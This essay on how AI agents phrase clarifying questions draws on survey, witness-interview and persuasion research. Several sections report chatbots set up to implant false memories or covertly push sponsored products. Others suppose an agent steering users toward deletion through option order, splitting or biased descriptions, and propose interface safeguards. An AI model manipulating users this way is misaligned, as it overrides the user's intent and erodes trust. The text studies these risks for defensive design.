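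People skip open questions much more often than closed ones. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* covers 92 open questions from the center's online surveys. On average, about 18% of people left them blank, compared with 1–2% for closed questions. Nonresponse rates ranged from 3%, for a question asking Democrats whom they wanted as their presidential nominee, to 52%, for one asking what other measures would do a lot to reduce racial inequality. The effort needed to answer made the most difference. The median rate for questions that took the most thought was three times the rate for the easiest ones.

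A narrower Pew analysis, *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023), covered 30 questions put to full national samples. The median nonresponse rate was 13%. It was 17% for questions asking for several sentences and 12% for those asking for one word or a short sentence. People on phones skipped questions more often than people at computers (15% against 11%) and wrote less when they answered. People with less formal education also skipped more often. Pew counted entries like "??" as responses, so the share of useful answers is lower than these figures suggest.

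The gap between Geer's near-universal response and Pew's 18% is smaller than it looks. The surveys Geer used had interviewers, and a person is harder to ignore than a text box. An agent's question also comes with a text box, but it is about a job the user has just asked for, which should make an answer more likely. "What would you like done with the old records?" seems closer to the question about the nominee than to the one about inequality, at least for a manager who already knows what they want. How an agent should treat users who don't yet know is a separate problem.

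Some small changes improve the quality of answers. Haaland and colleagues cite evidence that people write more and take longer over a question when a sentence tells them it is important. They recommend stating roughly how much text is needed, keeping open questions few, and asking them early. An agent might add, "One sentence is enough. I'll ask about details afterwards."

If the user skips the open question, the agent can still show the options, but it should log that the user saw them without answering the question first.

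### The rule for interviewing witnesses

Asking open questions first is an established rule in interviewing child witnesses. The best-known version is the NICHD protocol, a script that Michael Lamb and colleagues developed at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. The interviewer begins by telling the child that it is fine to say "I don't know" and to correct the interviewer's mistakes. The child then practises by describing an ordinary recent event. The interviewer starts the main part with an invitation such as "Tell me why you came to talk to me today" and keeps using invitations for as long as they produce information. These often repeat the child's own words, as in "You mentioned a car. Tell me more about the car."

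Next, the interviewer asks specific questions about details the child has already raised. The protocol leaves option-posing questions, such as "Was it day or night?", until the end, and allows them only for essential facts that are still missing. When the child chooses an option, the interviewer follows up with an open invitation to say more about it. An agent could easily copy that last step. After the manager picks "keep both numbers", it could ask whether there is anything it should know about how the company uses them.

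The reason to ask an open question first is that the answers tend to be more accurate. Researchers have repeatedly tested this by staging an event, such as a visit from a stranger, and later interviewing children about it, so they know exactly what happened. Children report fewer details in response to open questions alone than to the full set of questions, but a larger share of those details is correct. An open question makes the child recall something, while a child given two options can recognize one or guess. Amanda Waterman, Mark Blades and Christopher Spencer showed how strong the urge to guess can be by asking children nonsensical questions. Most children answered yes-or-no questions like "Is a jumper angrier than a tree?", but they usually admitted they didn't know when a nonsensical question was open.

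Interviewers find the rule hard to follow from training alone, which is why the protocol scripts so much of the interview. In a 2007 review of studies from four countries, Lamb and colleagues reported that interviewers who used the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions as those who didn't, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones. This result concerns interviewers' behaviour, but it suggests that designers should build the order into an agent's software and not just recommend it in a prompt.

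Misleading questions can have lasting effects on adults' memories too, and a chatbot can make them worse. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of a robbery. Some participants then answered questions from a written survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot running on a language model. Five of the questions were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers had parked their car, although they had arrived on foot. The language-model chatbot also confirmed participants' wrong answers and elaborated on them. It induced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. A week later, the number of false memories it had induced had not fallen.

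In a 2025 follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discuss it with a chatbot. A chatbot that slipped in false details led to more false recollections than a misleading summary did. In both experiments, the researchers set up the chatbots to mislead, so the results don't show how often ordinary agents mislead people. They do suggest that an agent should avoid congratulating users on the option they picked.

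Neither experiment tested whether an open question at the start would have protected anyone, and earlier research is mixed. Fiona Gabbert and colleagues found in 2012 that witnesses who first wrote a full account, using a structured booklet, were better at resisting misleading information afterwards. But in 2009 Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that participants who answered specific questions about a film before hearing a misleading account of it were more likely to repeat the false details. So options may still influence users who have already stated their intent. This is another reason to save users' words, since the saved text won't change even if their memory of it does.

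### From memory to intent

Research on witnesses assumes that something happened and that the interviewer wants to find out what. The manager's instruction partly fits this assumption, because before the agent asked anything, the manager already had a particular batch of records in mind and wanted the duplicates merged. Asking about that intent is much like asking about a memory. If an option the agent offers replaces the intent, the manager will notice the error in the finished work.

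The manager had not formed a view about conflicting phone numbers, so there is nothing to recall and no staged event to score the answer against. For this kind of question, the witness research gives no reason to hold the options back. Its accuracy figures don't carry over either, because "accurate" has no clear meaning until the person has formed a view.

Suggestions also affect witnesses and users differently. If a witness adopts a detail from the interviewer's question, the testimony is contaminated even if the detail is true. But a user who prefers an option to their original idea may simply have found a better idea. The manager might read "list the conflicts for me to check" and realize that the addresses need the same treatment. An agent that refused to offer anything the user hadn't already mentioned would be less useful without being any more obedient.

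The four-step design handles this by treating the open answer as fixed for what it covers and using options for what it leaves open. In practice, it will often be unclear what the answer covers. An agent that prefers to archive records could decide that "merge them" leaves unclear what should happen to inactive customers, and reopen the question in step 4. Requiring every option to fit the saved answer limits this, but the agent still decides which options fit.

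The wording of those later options matters too. In January 2002, Pew asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic policy or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy and 34% foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism" instead, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% the war on terrorism. An agent could reasonably offer either pair of options and, depending on which it used, receive opposite instructions.

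Researchers could test the design on agents with a randomized comparison like the one described earlier. They would give users tasks with a definite but unstated intent, then show one group the options immediately and the other group the options only after an open question. Some tasks should depend on details that users hadn't considered, since an open question probably helps least with those.

### Open questions that lead

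A question with no options can still push people towards an answer. In a classic study, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "smashed into" or, in other versions, made contact with each other. Students could give any speed. Their estimates averaged 34 miles per hour for "hit" and about 40 for "smashed into". In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer asked students a week after the film whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed" group reported some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group.

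Economists sometimes use the effect deliberately. Haaland and colleagues describe studies that ask people what makes them angry about a policy, such as immigration, to put them in an angry mood before the next question. A neutral version would ask for the first thing that comes to mind. In another study, Stefanie Stantcheva asked randomly chosen groups open questions about how trade affected either what they bought or their jobs, to focus their attention on one or the other.

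For an agent, the likeliest fault is a verb that assumes the answer.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Leading | "How would you like me to remove the old customer records?" |
| Neutral | "What would you like done with the old customer records?" |

Both are open questions by the usual definition. The manager could reply to the first with "Don't remove anything, just merge the duplicates", but that means contradicting the agent, and someone skimming the message may start thinking about backups and deletion dates instead. The second assumes only that something should happen to the records, which was already in the manager's instruction. Even a neutral question draws attention to its topic, and Haaland and colleagues think this is hard to avoid in any survey. It is safest to take the key words from the user's instruction, just as interviewers following the NICHD protocol use the interviewee's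 own words. For example, the agent could ask, "You asked me to clean up the old customer records. What would you like that to involve?" This is slightly clumsy but introduces almost nothing new.

### AI interviewers in software projects

Requirements elicitation, the work of finding out what clients want before building their software, is the nearest established practice to an agent's clarifying questions. Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of it. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, built a chatbot that conducts the whole interview and tested it in 33 role-plays. The participants, mostly computer science students, read a description of a hair and nail salon or a ski resort and answered as its representative. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its instructions were three sentences long in some interviews and included a detailed guide to good interviewing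 in the others.

With the short prompt, the bot at least partly uncovered up to 73.7% of the requirements in the descriptions. It also made more suggestions, with about 15% of its questions introducing something the participant hadn't mentioned, compared with 10% under the long prompt. For example, it asked whether the client would like extra features "such as appointment reminders, loyalty programs, or feedback collection". Korn and colleagues noticed that such suggestions occasionally influenced the direction of the conversation. With the long prompt, the bot asked more general questions, such as what an online customer portal should accomplish. The researchers thought this style might suit these interviews better because it reduces the interviewer's influence on the answers.

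That is a plausible reading of the transcripts, but the study didn't measure influence. Each participant's needs were written on a sheet, so any feature a participant accepted that wasn't on the sheet must have come from the conversation. Counting those features under each prompt would have been an easy way to get a rough measure of steering. Real clients might be easier or harder to steer than the students, who had no business to run and could agree to a loyalty programme without paying for it.

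The bot doesn't seem to have uncovered many fewer requirements by asking more general questions. Korn and colleagues found no significant difference between the prompts in how many it uncovered, although with the long prompt it missed two of the salon's eight requirements in every interview. With so few interviews, they might not have detected a moderate difference.

In other studies, models write questions for human interviewers to ask. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) took moments from real interviews and compared the interviewer's next question with one from GPT-4o. Raters judged the model's questions no worse for relevance, clarity and informativeness, and better when the model and the people writing questions were both told to avoid a common mistake. But none of these three scales would catch a leading question. "How would you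 like me to remove the old customer records?" is relevant and clear, and would probably get an informative reply, even though it assumes the user wants the records removed.

*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) describes a system that listens to an interview and suggests follow-up questions on request. The researchers instructed it to keep these questions open, non-leading and under 20 words. They compared 21 untrained interviewers who used the system with 22 trained interviewers who had no AI help. The interviewers using the system asked about three times as many follow-up questions per topic (3.43 versus 1.15) but covered fewer topics (9.6 versus 14.5). Because the groups differed in training as well as tools, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording rule.

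The system also influences the interview earlier, when it prepares the script. It takes the topics from business goals that a language model extracts from companies' annual reports. For video streaming, the goal "Maximize engagement on personalized dashboard" became the topic "Personalized home recommendations". Even if every question on that topic were open and neutral, a viewer who mainly wants to spend less time watching would have to bring that up unprompted, because the interview is planned around the goals of companies that want people to keep watching.

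## Does shuffling the options remove the advantage of coming first?

Even after an open question, the agent often has to list options for the points that the answer left unclear. If it always puts its preferred option first, that option may gain from its position alone. Shuffling the list prevents the same option from always having this advantage, and it takes only a few lines of code and no extra effort from the user. Pollsters also shuffle options, which spreads the advantage across many respondents and makes the percentages more accurate. But a manager using an agent answers only once and has to live with the result, and whichever option happens to come first may still sway that answer.

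### Why people favour one end of a list

In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) traced order effects mainly to limited effort. Comparing every option is tiring, so people often settle for one that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Someone reading down a list may stop at the first acceptable option. Early options also get more thought, because readers still have them in mind when they reach the later ones. Much of that thought goes into finding reasons to choose an option rather than reject it.

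When people hear a list, the later options have the advantage instead. Each new option interrupts thinking about the one before it, and interviewers usually pause longest after the last. The last option is also the freshest in memory. Researchers call an advantage for early options a primacy effect and an advantage for late ones a recency effect. Users are therefore likely to favour the top option in a coding agent's on-screen menu, but the last option when a voice assistant reads the same menu aloud.

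If this theory is right, order should matter most when the list is long, several options seem about equally suitable, and the person has little reason to try hard. A manager who already knows that the duplicates need merging will look for "merge" wherever it appears in the list.

### How much position is worth

Krosnick and Alwin tested the theory with the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American interview survey. People saw a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and picked the three most desirable. About two thirds got the list in its usual order, and the rest got it in reverse.

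Honesty was third on the usual card and eleventh on the reversed one, and the share of people who picked it fell from 66% to 48%. Good manners went from the top to the bottom, and its share fell from 26% to 10%. Consideration for others rose from 25% to 40%, which made it the third most popular quality instead of the sixth. Qualities near the middle of the list barely changed. The effect was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. The assignment of cards was not perfectly random, and the group with the usual card was better educated, but Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

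Agents rarely show 13 options, so a gap of 17 points is probably near the top of the range. Short lists have produced much smaller effects. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Each experiment offered two options and reversed their order for a random half of the sample. On average, an option gained 2.2 percentage points from coming last. About 19% of the experiments found a statistically significant advantage for the last option, 2% found one for the first, and the rest found no significant difference.

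That average may understate the problem for agents. Holbrook and colleagues found larger effects when questions were hard to understand, when the options were full sentences, and when people had already answered many questions. Coding agents often explain each option in a sentence and may ask several questions in a row.

Recency effects were also more common when the question's wording showed people that they should wait for the options ("Which of the following...") than when they could start answering early, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" After hearing the first sentence of that example, some people already have an answer and just listen for the option that matches it. This gives some support to asking an open question before showing a list. But Holbrook and colleagues point out that early answering could favour the option people hear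 first. That effect and the recency effect might then cancel out in the averages while both still affected individuals.

Elections provide evidence from choices with real consequences. Since 1975, California has drawn lots to decide the order of candidates in statewide races. Ho and Imai analysed 80 of these races, with 473 candidates, from 1978 to 2002 in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008). They estimated how many percentage points a candidate gained by being listed first rather than anywhere else.

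| Candidates | Gain in general elections | Gain in primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.2 |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 | 3.4 |

In a general election, most voters can choose by party label, and the major parties gained no measurable advantage from being listed first. Candidates in a party's primary all have the same label, so voters have less information. Ho and Imai estimated that a different order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries.

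The contrast probably applies to agents better than the percentages do. A manager who knows what should happen to the records is like a voter who knows which party to support, while one who must choose between database designs with unfamiliar names is closer to a primary voter. But a manager has more reason than a voter to read all the options, because the manager's answer decides the outcome and a single vote almost never does.

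Some larger estimates of ballot effects are unreliable. Center for Civic Design (2025), in guidance on randomizing ballots, repeats a finding that George W. Bush gained 10 points in the 2000 presidential election by being listed first instead of last. Ho and Imai re-examined that result. California draws one random order and rotates it through its 80 districts in a fixed sequence, and the districts that listed Bush near the top happened to have more registered Republicans. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other positions, the advantage shrank to about one point, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

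### People and language models on the same kind of list

Developers often test an agent's questions on simulated users, but a simulated user that runs on a language model may be a poor stand-in for a real person when testing the effects of option order. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models lists of 48 song titles in random order and asked them to pick four whose lyrics they wanted to read. Most models chose about equally often from every position. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured the top. The researchers compared this with data from Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. People favoured the top of the list far more strongly, probably because few of them looked through all 48.

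People listened to the songs and decided how many to try, while the models read lyrics and always tried four, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark. A list of 48 songs is also very different from a menu of three interpretations of an instruction. Still, a developer who finds no order effect with simulated users shouldn't assume that real users won't show one.

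*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied people and AI answering the same questions. People chose option 1 on 38.2% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 20.9% of the time on other multiple-choice tests, where the order was random. The researchers took the gap as a sign of position bias but thought the bias was too small to affect their conclusions.

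It can't show that, because the GPQA source file stores the correct answer first and the study's interface kept that order, so option 1 was always correct. People's accuracy on the GPQA questions in the study's test set was 38.3%, almost exactly the share who chose option 1, and people with no position bias could have produced both numbers. The 20.9% isn't a fair comparison either, because the study allowed questions with 2 to 11 options, and a random guess lands on option 1 less often when the list is longer. If the interface had shuffled the GPQA answers, the researchers could have separated the effect of knowledge from the effect of position.

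In another part of the study, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, before giving their own. Xu and colleagues report that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. That fits the theory of limited effort. But the researchers based this observation on reading through a small set of questions on which people had failed to use a correct suggestion, and they didn't vary the order of the suggestions. People may also have reasonably assumed that the AI had put its better answer first.

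### What shuffling does to the answers

Randomising the order makes the advantage of coming first fair, in that nobody can arrange to have it, but doesn't remove it. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) studied more than 29,000 local elections in California and found that candidates at the top of the ballot got more votes even though a lottery had set the order.

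Suppose an agent asks managers what to do with their old records, and 50% want them merged, 30% want them archived and 20% want them deleted. Four in five managers read the list and choose what they want. The rest take whichever option comes first, although their preferences are split in the same proportions.

| | What managers want | Chosen when "merge" is always first | Chosen when the order is random |
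|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 50% | 60% | 46.7% |
| Archive | 30% | 24% | 30.7% |
| Delete | 20% | 16% | 22.7% |
| Managers who get the wrong result | | 10% | 13.3% |

The careful managers contribute 40, 24 and 16 points in both cases. When "merge" is always first, the careless 20% all choose it, which brings merge's share to 60%. Half of them wanted to merge, so the other half, 10% of all managers, get the wrong result. When the order is random, the careless managers split evenly and add 6.7 points to each option. Only a third of them find what they want at the top, so the other two thirds, 13.3% of all managers, get the wrong result.

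Shuffling therefore makes the percentages more accurate but the individual answers less accurate. Some managers who wanted merging get archiving and some who wanted archiving get merging, so most of the mistakes cancel out, and *D*, the distance between what managers chose and what they wanted, falls from 10 points to 3.3. This would suit a pollster, who needs accurate percentages. Krosnick and Alwin noted in 1987 that randomizing would turn order effects into random noise but would still distort each person's answer.

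Shuffling stops an option from gaining because the agent favours it, but a slight pull towards equal shares remains, which helps rare options and hurts common ones. Shuffling also spreads the mistakes evenly across managers. When "merge" always comes first, nobody who wants to merge gets the wrong result, but one in five of the others do. When the order is random, every manager has a 13.3% risk of a wrong result, whatever they want. This matters because an agent asks partly to catch the people whose request is unusual.

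Whether shuffling helps depends on how trustworthy the agent's ordering is. With three options, putting the agent's best guess first produces fewer wrong results than shuffling if that guess is right more than a third of the time, which a useful agent should manage easily. But suppose the agent always lists deletion first, perhaps because it is the quickest job to finish. Then 36% of managers choose deletion and 16% get the wrong result. Shuffling raises the error rate by 3.3 percentage points if the agent's ordering is honest and well informed, and lowers it by 2.7 points if the agent is steering towards deletion.

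Those totals count every mistake equally, but a manager would consider some mistakes worse than others. In the example, no one deletes records by accident when "merge" is always first, but 5.3% of managers do when the order is random. The software can prevent this by choosing the first option at random from only the reversible ones. Accidental deletions in the example then fall to zero, and the overall error rate falls to 12%. This biases the answers against deletion, but a developer has chosen that bias openly and the agent can't change it.

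The example's figure of one careless manager in five is deliberately high. If the average result of the Gallup experiments came from a small group who always took the last option, that group would be about one person in fifty. At that rate, 1% of the results in the example would be wrong with "merge" first and 1.3% with a random order, a difference that hardly anyone would notice.

Shuffling also lets a developer find out which situation applies. In the example, 60% of managers choose "merge" when it is first and 40% when it isn't. The 20-point gap is the share who take whatever comes first. The other 80% read the list, and dividing 40% by 80% gives the true preference for "merge", 50%. If "merge" always came first, the developer would see only the 60% and could not tell careless managers from satisfied ones. The calculation needs many answers, so it suits a question that an assistant asks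 thousands of people.

### When one user answers once

Correcting the average doesn't help a manager who answers only once. But if the software recorded the order of the options, the position of the chosen option helps show how reliable that answer is. In the example, anyone who chose an option lower down the list wanted it. There was an 83% chance that someone who chose "merge" from the top wanted to merge, but only a 56% chance that someone who chose "delete" from the top wanted to delete. Real people don't follow this pattern as neatly, and some will skip to the middle or the end. Still, it makes sense to treat a destructive choice from the top of the list as less certain than the same choice from further down.

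The software could then ask again, with a different option at the top. A manager who picks whatever comes first would give two different answers, which would reveal the problem. The software has to choose the second order deliberately, because a fresh shuffle of three options would put the same one on top a third of the time. Asking everyone twice would be tiresome. If the software repeated the question only when someone chose the top option, it would still ask 47% of managers again. If it repeated the question only when that option was "delete", it would ask 12% again.

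Krosnick and Alwin's survey weakly supports this idea. After choosing the three most desirable qualities, people used the same card to choose the three least important, and this time the order made almost no difference. The researchers thought this was because people now knew the list better and had fewer qualities left to consider. Familiarity might also reduce the effect of order when a question is repeated. But the survey's second question was different from its first, and people who see the same question twice may repeat their answer just to be consistent. If the two answers disagree, the agent should ask the manager to say in their own words what they want, rather than pick the answer it prefers.

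The agent could also require a short reason with the choice. If the manager picks "delete" and types "they're duplicates", the mismatch is obvious to the agent and to anyone who later reads the log. But according to the theory of order effects, people already tend to think of reasons in favour of early options, so many could probably justify a choice they had barely considered. A reason is most useful when it mentions a fact that can be checked against the records.

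Krosnick and Alwin suggested telling people that the question is difficult and needs concentration, and shortening the list, though they had tested neither remedy. An agent could easily do both, for example by offering three options instead of six and beginning with "This decides whether any records are permanently removed." Unlike shuffling, these measures are meant to reduce the number of careless answers. If they cut the careless share in the example from 20% to 10%, they would halve the errors under any order.

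### Lists that should keep their order

Shuffling makes a list harder to read when its order carries meaning. If "one year, two years, five years" becomes "two years, five years, one year", people have to stop and sort it, and some will misread it. The same goes for scales that run from "never" to "always". Order effects also seem to be smaller on rating scales, so shuffling has less bias to remove. If position is still a concern, the interface can reverse the whole scale for a random half of users, which keeps the steps in sequence.

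Shuffling is riskier with lists that people know by heart. Someone who approves dozens of routine actions a day may press the same key each time without reading. If "allow" and "deny" swap places, that person will eventually approve something they meant to refuse. Menus that appear often should therefore keep the same order. If a question recurs during one job, the agent can randomize the order the first time and then keep it for that user, so that different users still see different orders.

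"Other" and "none of these" make sense only after the options they refer to, so they belong at the end, even though fewer people may choose them there. An option worded "as above, but keep a backup" needs rewriting before it can be shuffled. Shuffling also means that "number 2" may be a different option for each of two colleagues discussing a choice, which is a good reason to record the option's text in the log as well as its number.

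### Why the interface should do the shuffling

Until 1975, California law gave incumbents the first place on the ballot in most statewide elections, much as some coding agents list their recommended option first. The state's Supreme Court struck down this rule and also ruled against alphabetical order. The state now uses a lottery. Officials put each letter of the alphabet in an opaque capsule of the same size, weight and colour, shake the container vigorously and draw the capsules one at a time. They must tell the press and the parties in advance and let the public watch. The list of candidates is final before the draw, so nobody can change it to suit the result. When Ho and Imai tested 23 of the alphabets drawn this way, they found no sign that the order wasn't random.

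An agent's question could follow a similar procedure.

1. The model hands its options to the interface as an unordered set.
2. The interface fixes their text and then draws an order, with every allowed order equally likely.
3. It shows the list and logs the order together with the answer.
4. It tells the model which option the user chose, but not where that option stood.

If the model shuffled the options, it could put the one it favours first and call the order random, and nobody could tell from a single list. Even if it didn't do this deliberately, its guess about what the user wants could easily affect the order, because the same process produces both. If the model had the order before writing the options, it could also adjust the wording, for instance by making the first option vague enough for almost anyone to accept. When the interface shuffles the options after the text is final, the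 model can't influence the order or fit the wording to it, and an auditor can check the log to see whether each option came first equally often.

Every option should have an equal chance of coming first, because a random order that gives some options better odds can still serve the operator, as Banchio and colleagues showed. The interface should also randomize the order separately for each question. If it rotated the list from one user to the next, the rotation might line up with a pattern in who was asking, as California's did with Republican districts.

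The fourth step guards against an agent using an answer's position as an excuse to question any answer it dislikes. Position does affect how far an answer can be trusted, but it is safer for the interface to account for this with a fixed rule, such as repeating the question after any irreversible choice from the top of the list, whether or not the agent favours that choice.

The agent can still regain some of the advantage because it decides what goes on the list. If it splits deletion into "delete now" and "delete after 30 days", deletion has two of the four chances of coming first, and its share in the example rises from 22.7% to 26%, although no manager wants it more than before. The interface could prevent this by shuffling the underlying actions and keeping both kinds of deletion together. A developer would have to define in advance which options are versions of the same action, so that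 the agent couldn't decide it case by case.

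## Does a separate, labelled recommendation have less pull?

Shuffling the options stops an agent from always putting its favourite first, but the agent can still write "(Recommended)" beside it, as some coding agents do. Another remedy is to take the recommendation out of the list and label it plainly as the agent's own view. To judge whether that works, it helps to consider separately four things that products often combine.

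The recommendation is the agent's view that one option is best, and the label tells the user whose view it is. The option also has a place in the list and may be the default. Any of these can occur without the others. If an agent describes one option as "quick and safe" and the rest as "slow", it has made a recommendation without labelling it. A form with "No" already ticked has a default that perhaps nobody recommends.

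Suppose the agent favours archiving the manager's old customers.

| | Combined | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Options | "Archive (Recommended): quick, safe and tidy", then "Merge duplicates: slower, copies may conflict", then "Delete: permanent" | In random order: "Merge duplicates: changes 900 records, reversible", "Delete: removes 4,000 records, irreversible", "Archive: hides 4,000 records, reversible" |
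| Selected at the start | Archive | Nothing |
| Where the agent gives its view | On the first option | Below the list, or after the manager answers: "My recommendation is to archive them, because nobody has opened most of them since 2023." |
| If the manager doesn't reply | The agent archives the records | The agent waits |

The manager gets the agent's advice in both versions. In the separated version, each description gives the same two facts, so the agent has less room to praise its favourite in the descriptions. The evidence on whether this format weakens the recommendation's pull comes mostly from shopping, politics and medicine, and usually concerns only one or two of the four components.

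### A label on a determined seller

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the shopping study with randomly sponsored products, also tested labels. Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of real titles. They promoted the sponsored books in one of five ways.

| How the software promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
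|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The model's words had a large effect on what participants chose here, while a book's place in the list made little difference. In the labelled version, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and the page marked each promoted book. More than half of the participants still chose a promoted book.

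The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 15.2 percentage points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have done nothing or may have prevented up to a quarter of the sponsored choices. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two versions, which slightly weakens the comparison. They ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, but they recruited both groups in the same way, and nothing suggests that the groups differed much.

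The labels helped participants identify the promoted books, raising their average accuracy score from 17.9% to 35.1%. But when participants learned at the end which books were sponsored and could take a dollar instead, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points with or without the labels. If the labels had already told people everything that mattered to them, the disclosure at the end should have changed fewer minds among people who saw them.

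An earlier experiment also found that noticing the persuasion isn't enough to cancel it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 61% noticed the steering. Overall, around 36% would have chosen the other product if the assistant had steered the other way, and the effect was weaker but still significant among those who noticed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for flattering chatbots. Detailed warnings changed what people thought of the AI, but none made people less susceptible to its advice.

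An interface that makes the agent describe every option in the same fields, with the same word limit, might reduce steering more than a label would. In the book experiment, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they attached far more caveats to the alternatives. Caveats and flat descriptions of the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did. When the researchers told the models to be subtle and to keep all the descriptions about the same length, the share of sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points, more than three times the fall that came with the labels. The instruction changed other things too, so the drop can't all be attributed to equal length.

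### How an adviser differs from an advertiser

The labelled shopping assistant was still told to steer people "strongly" towards sponsored books, so the experiment tested whether a label protects people from an assistant that is pushing a sale. A coding agent that gives its honest view, in one sentence, that archiving is best is a much milder case.

The labels also have nearly opposite meanings. "Sponsored" means that somebody paid for the promotion, which is a reason to discount it, while "Recommended" means that the agent has considered the options and thinks this one is best, which is a reason to listen. Even if "Sponsored" labels had cut sales in half, that wouldn't show that a "(Recommended)" tag weakens an option's pull, and the tag may well strengthen it.

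The books were chosen at random, so the assistant's enthusiasm for them gave participants no evidence of quality. A sincere agent may have searched the whole database before giving its view, so a manager who follows that view may be acting sensibly. The 61.2% figure measures influence, and a sincere agent's advice is meant to have some influence.

The detail about the descriptions carries over better. A model that has a reason to favour one option can push it through how it describes the others, and labelling the recommendation doesn't change those descriptions. Sincere agents can do this by accident, as in OpenAI's sample question, where the recommended option's drawbacks were harder to spot than those of another option.

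### Telling people more than whose view it is

A label may fail because it tells people something they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the notices around it varied.

Among people who saw no notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, it rose by 13.1 points. Nearly everyone in every group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost nothing. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

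For a clarifying question, this suggests that a bare "(Recommended)" is the least useful kind of label, especially if the descriptions already make the agent's preference obvious. It is more useful to include a reason: "I recommend archiving because it is the quickest to finish. I haven't checked how many records are duplicates." The manager, who cares about the duplicates, can then see why the agent's view might not apply. But participants in the experiment learned of a hidden campaign, which people tend to resent, and an agent with nothing to hide would probably get a weaker reaction. A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced the recommendation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a similar worry about organizations that misreport their purpose, and want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

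Research on human advisers gives another reason for caution: disclosing a conflict of interest could leave people worse off than not disclosing it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers with such a conflict, such as one who earns more when the client's estimate is too high. When the advisers disclosed the conflict, people discounted the advice, but not by enough. The advisers also exaggerated more, partly because they felt the disclosure gave them permission and partly to make up for the discount they expected.

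Training could lead a language model to word labelled recommendations more strongly, even if the model has no conscience for disclosure to ease. If developers reward an agent when users accept its recommendations, and users discount labelled ones, stronger wording will earn more reward. In the book experiment, the labelled models used almost the same tactics as the unlabelled ones, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. This is mildly reassuring at best, because those models were already instructed to persuade as hard as they could.

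Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory experiments disagree about whether disclosure works, and argue that it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors' biases are often unintentional, and a conflict can remain dangerous after it is disclosed. An agent that recommends deletion because it never thought of merging is much more like the biased doctor than the liar. It has no secret to disclose, so the label "this is my honest view" would be true but wouldn't tell the user that an option was missing.

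### What a default adds

A default, meaning an option that takes effect if the person does nothing, has a stronger and better-documented advantage. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, an option gained 0.68 standard deviations from being the default, and about 27 percentage points where people chose yes or no. The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a significant gain, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant loss.

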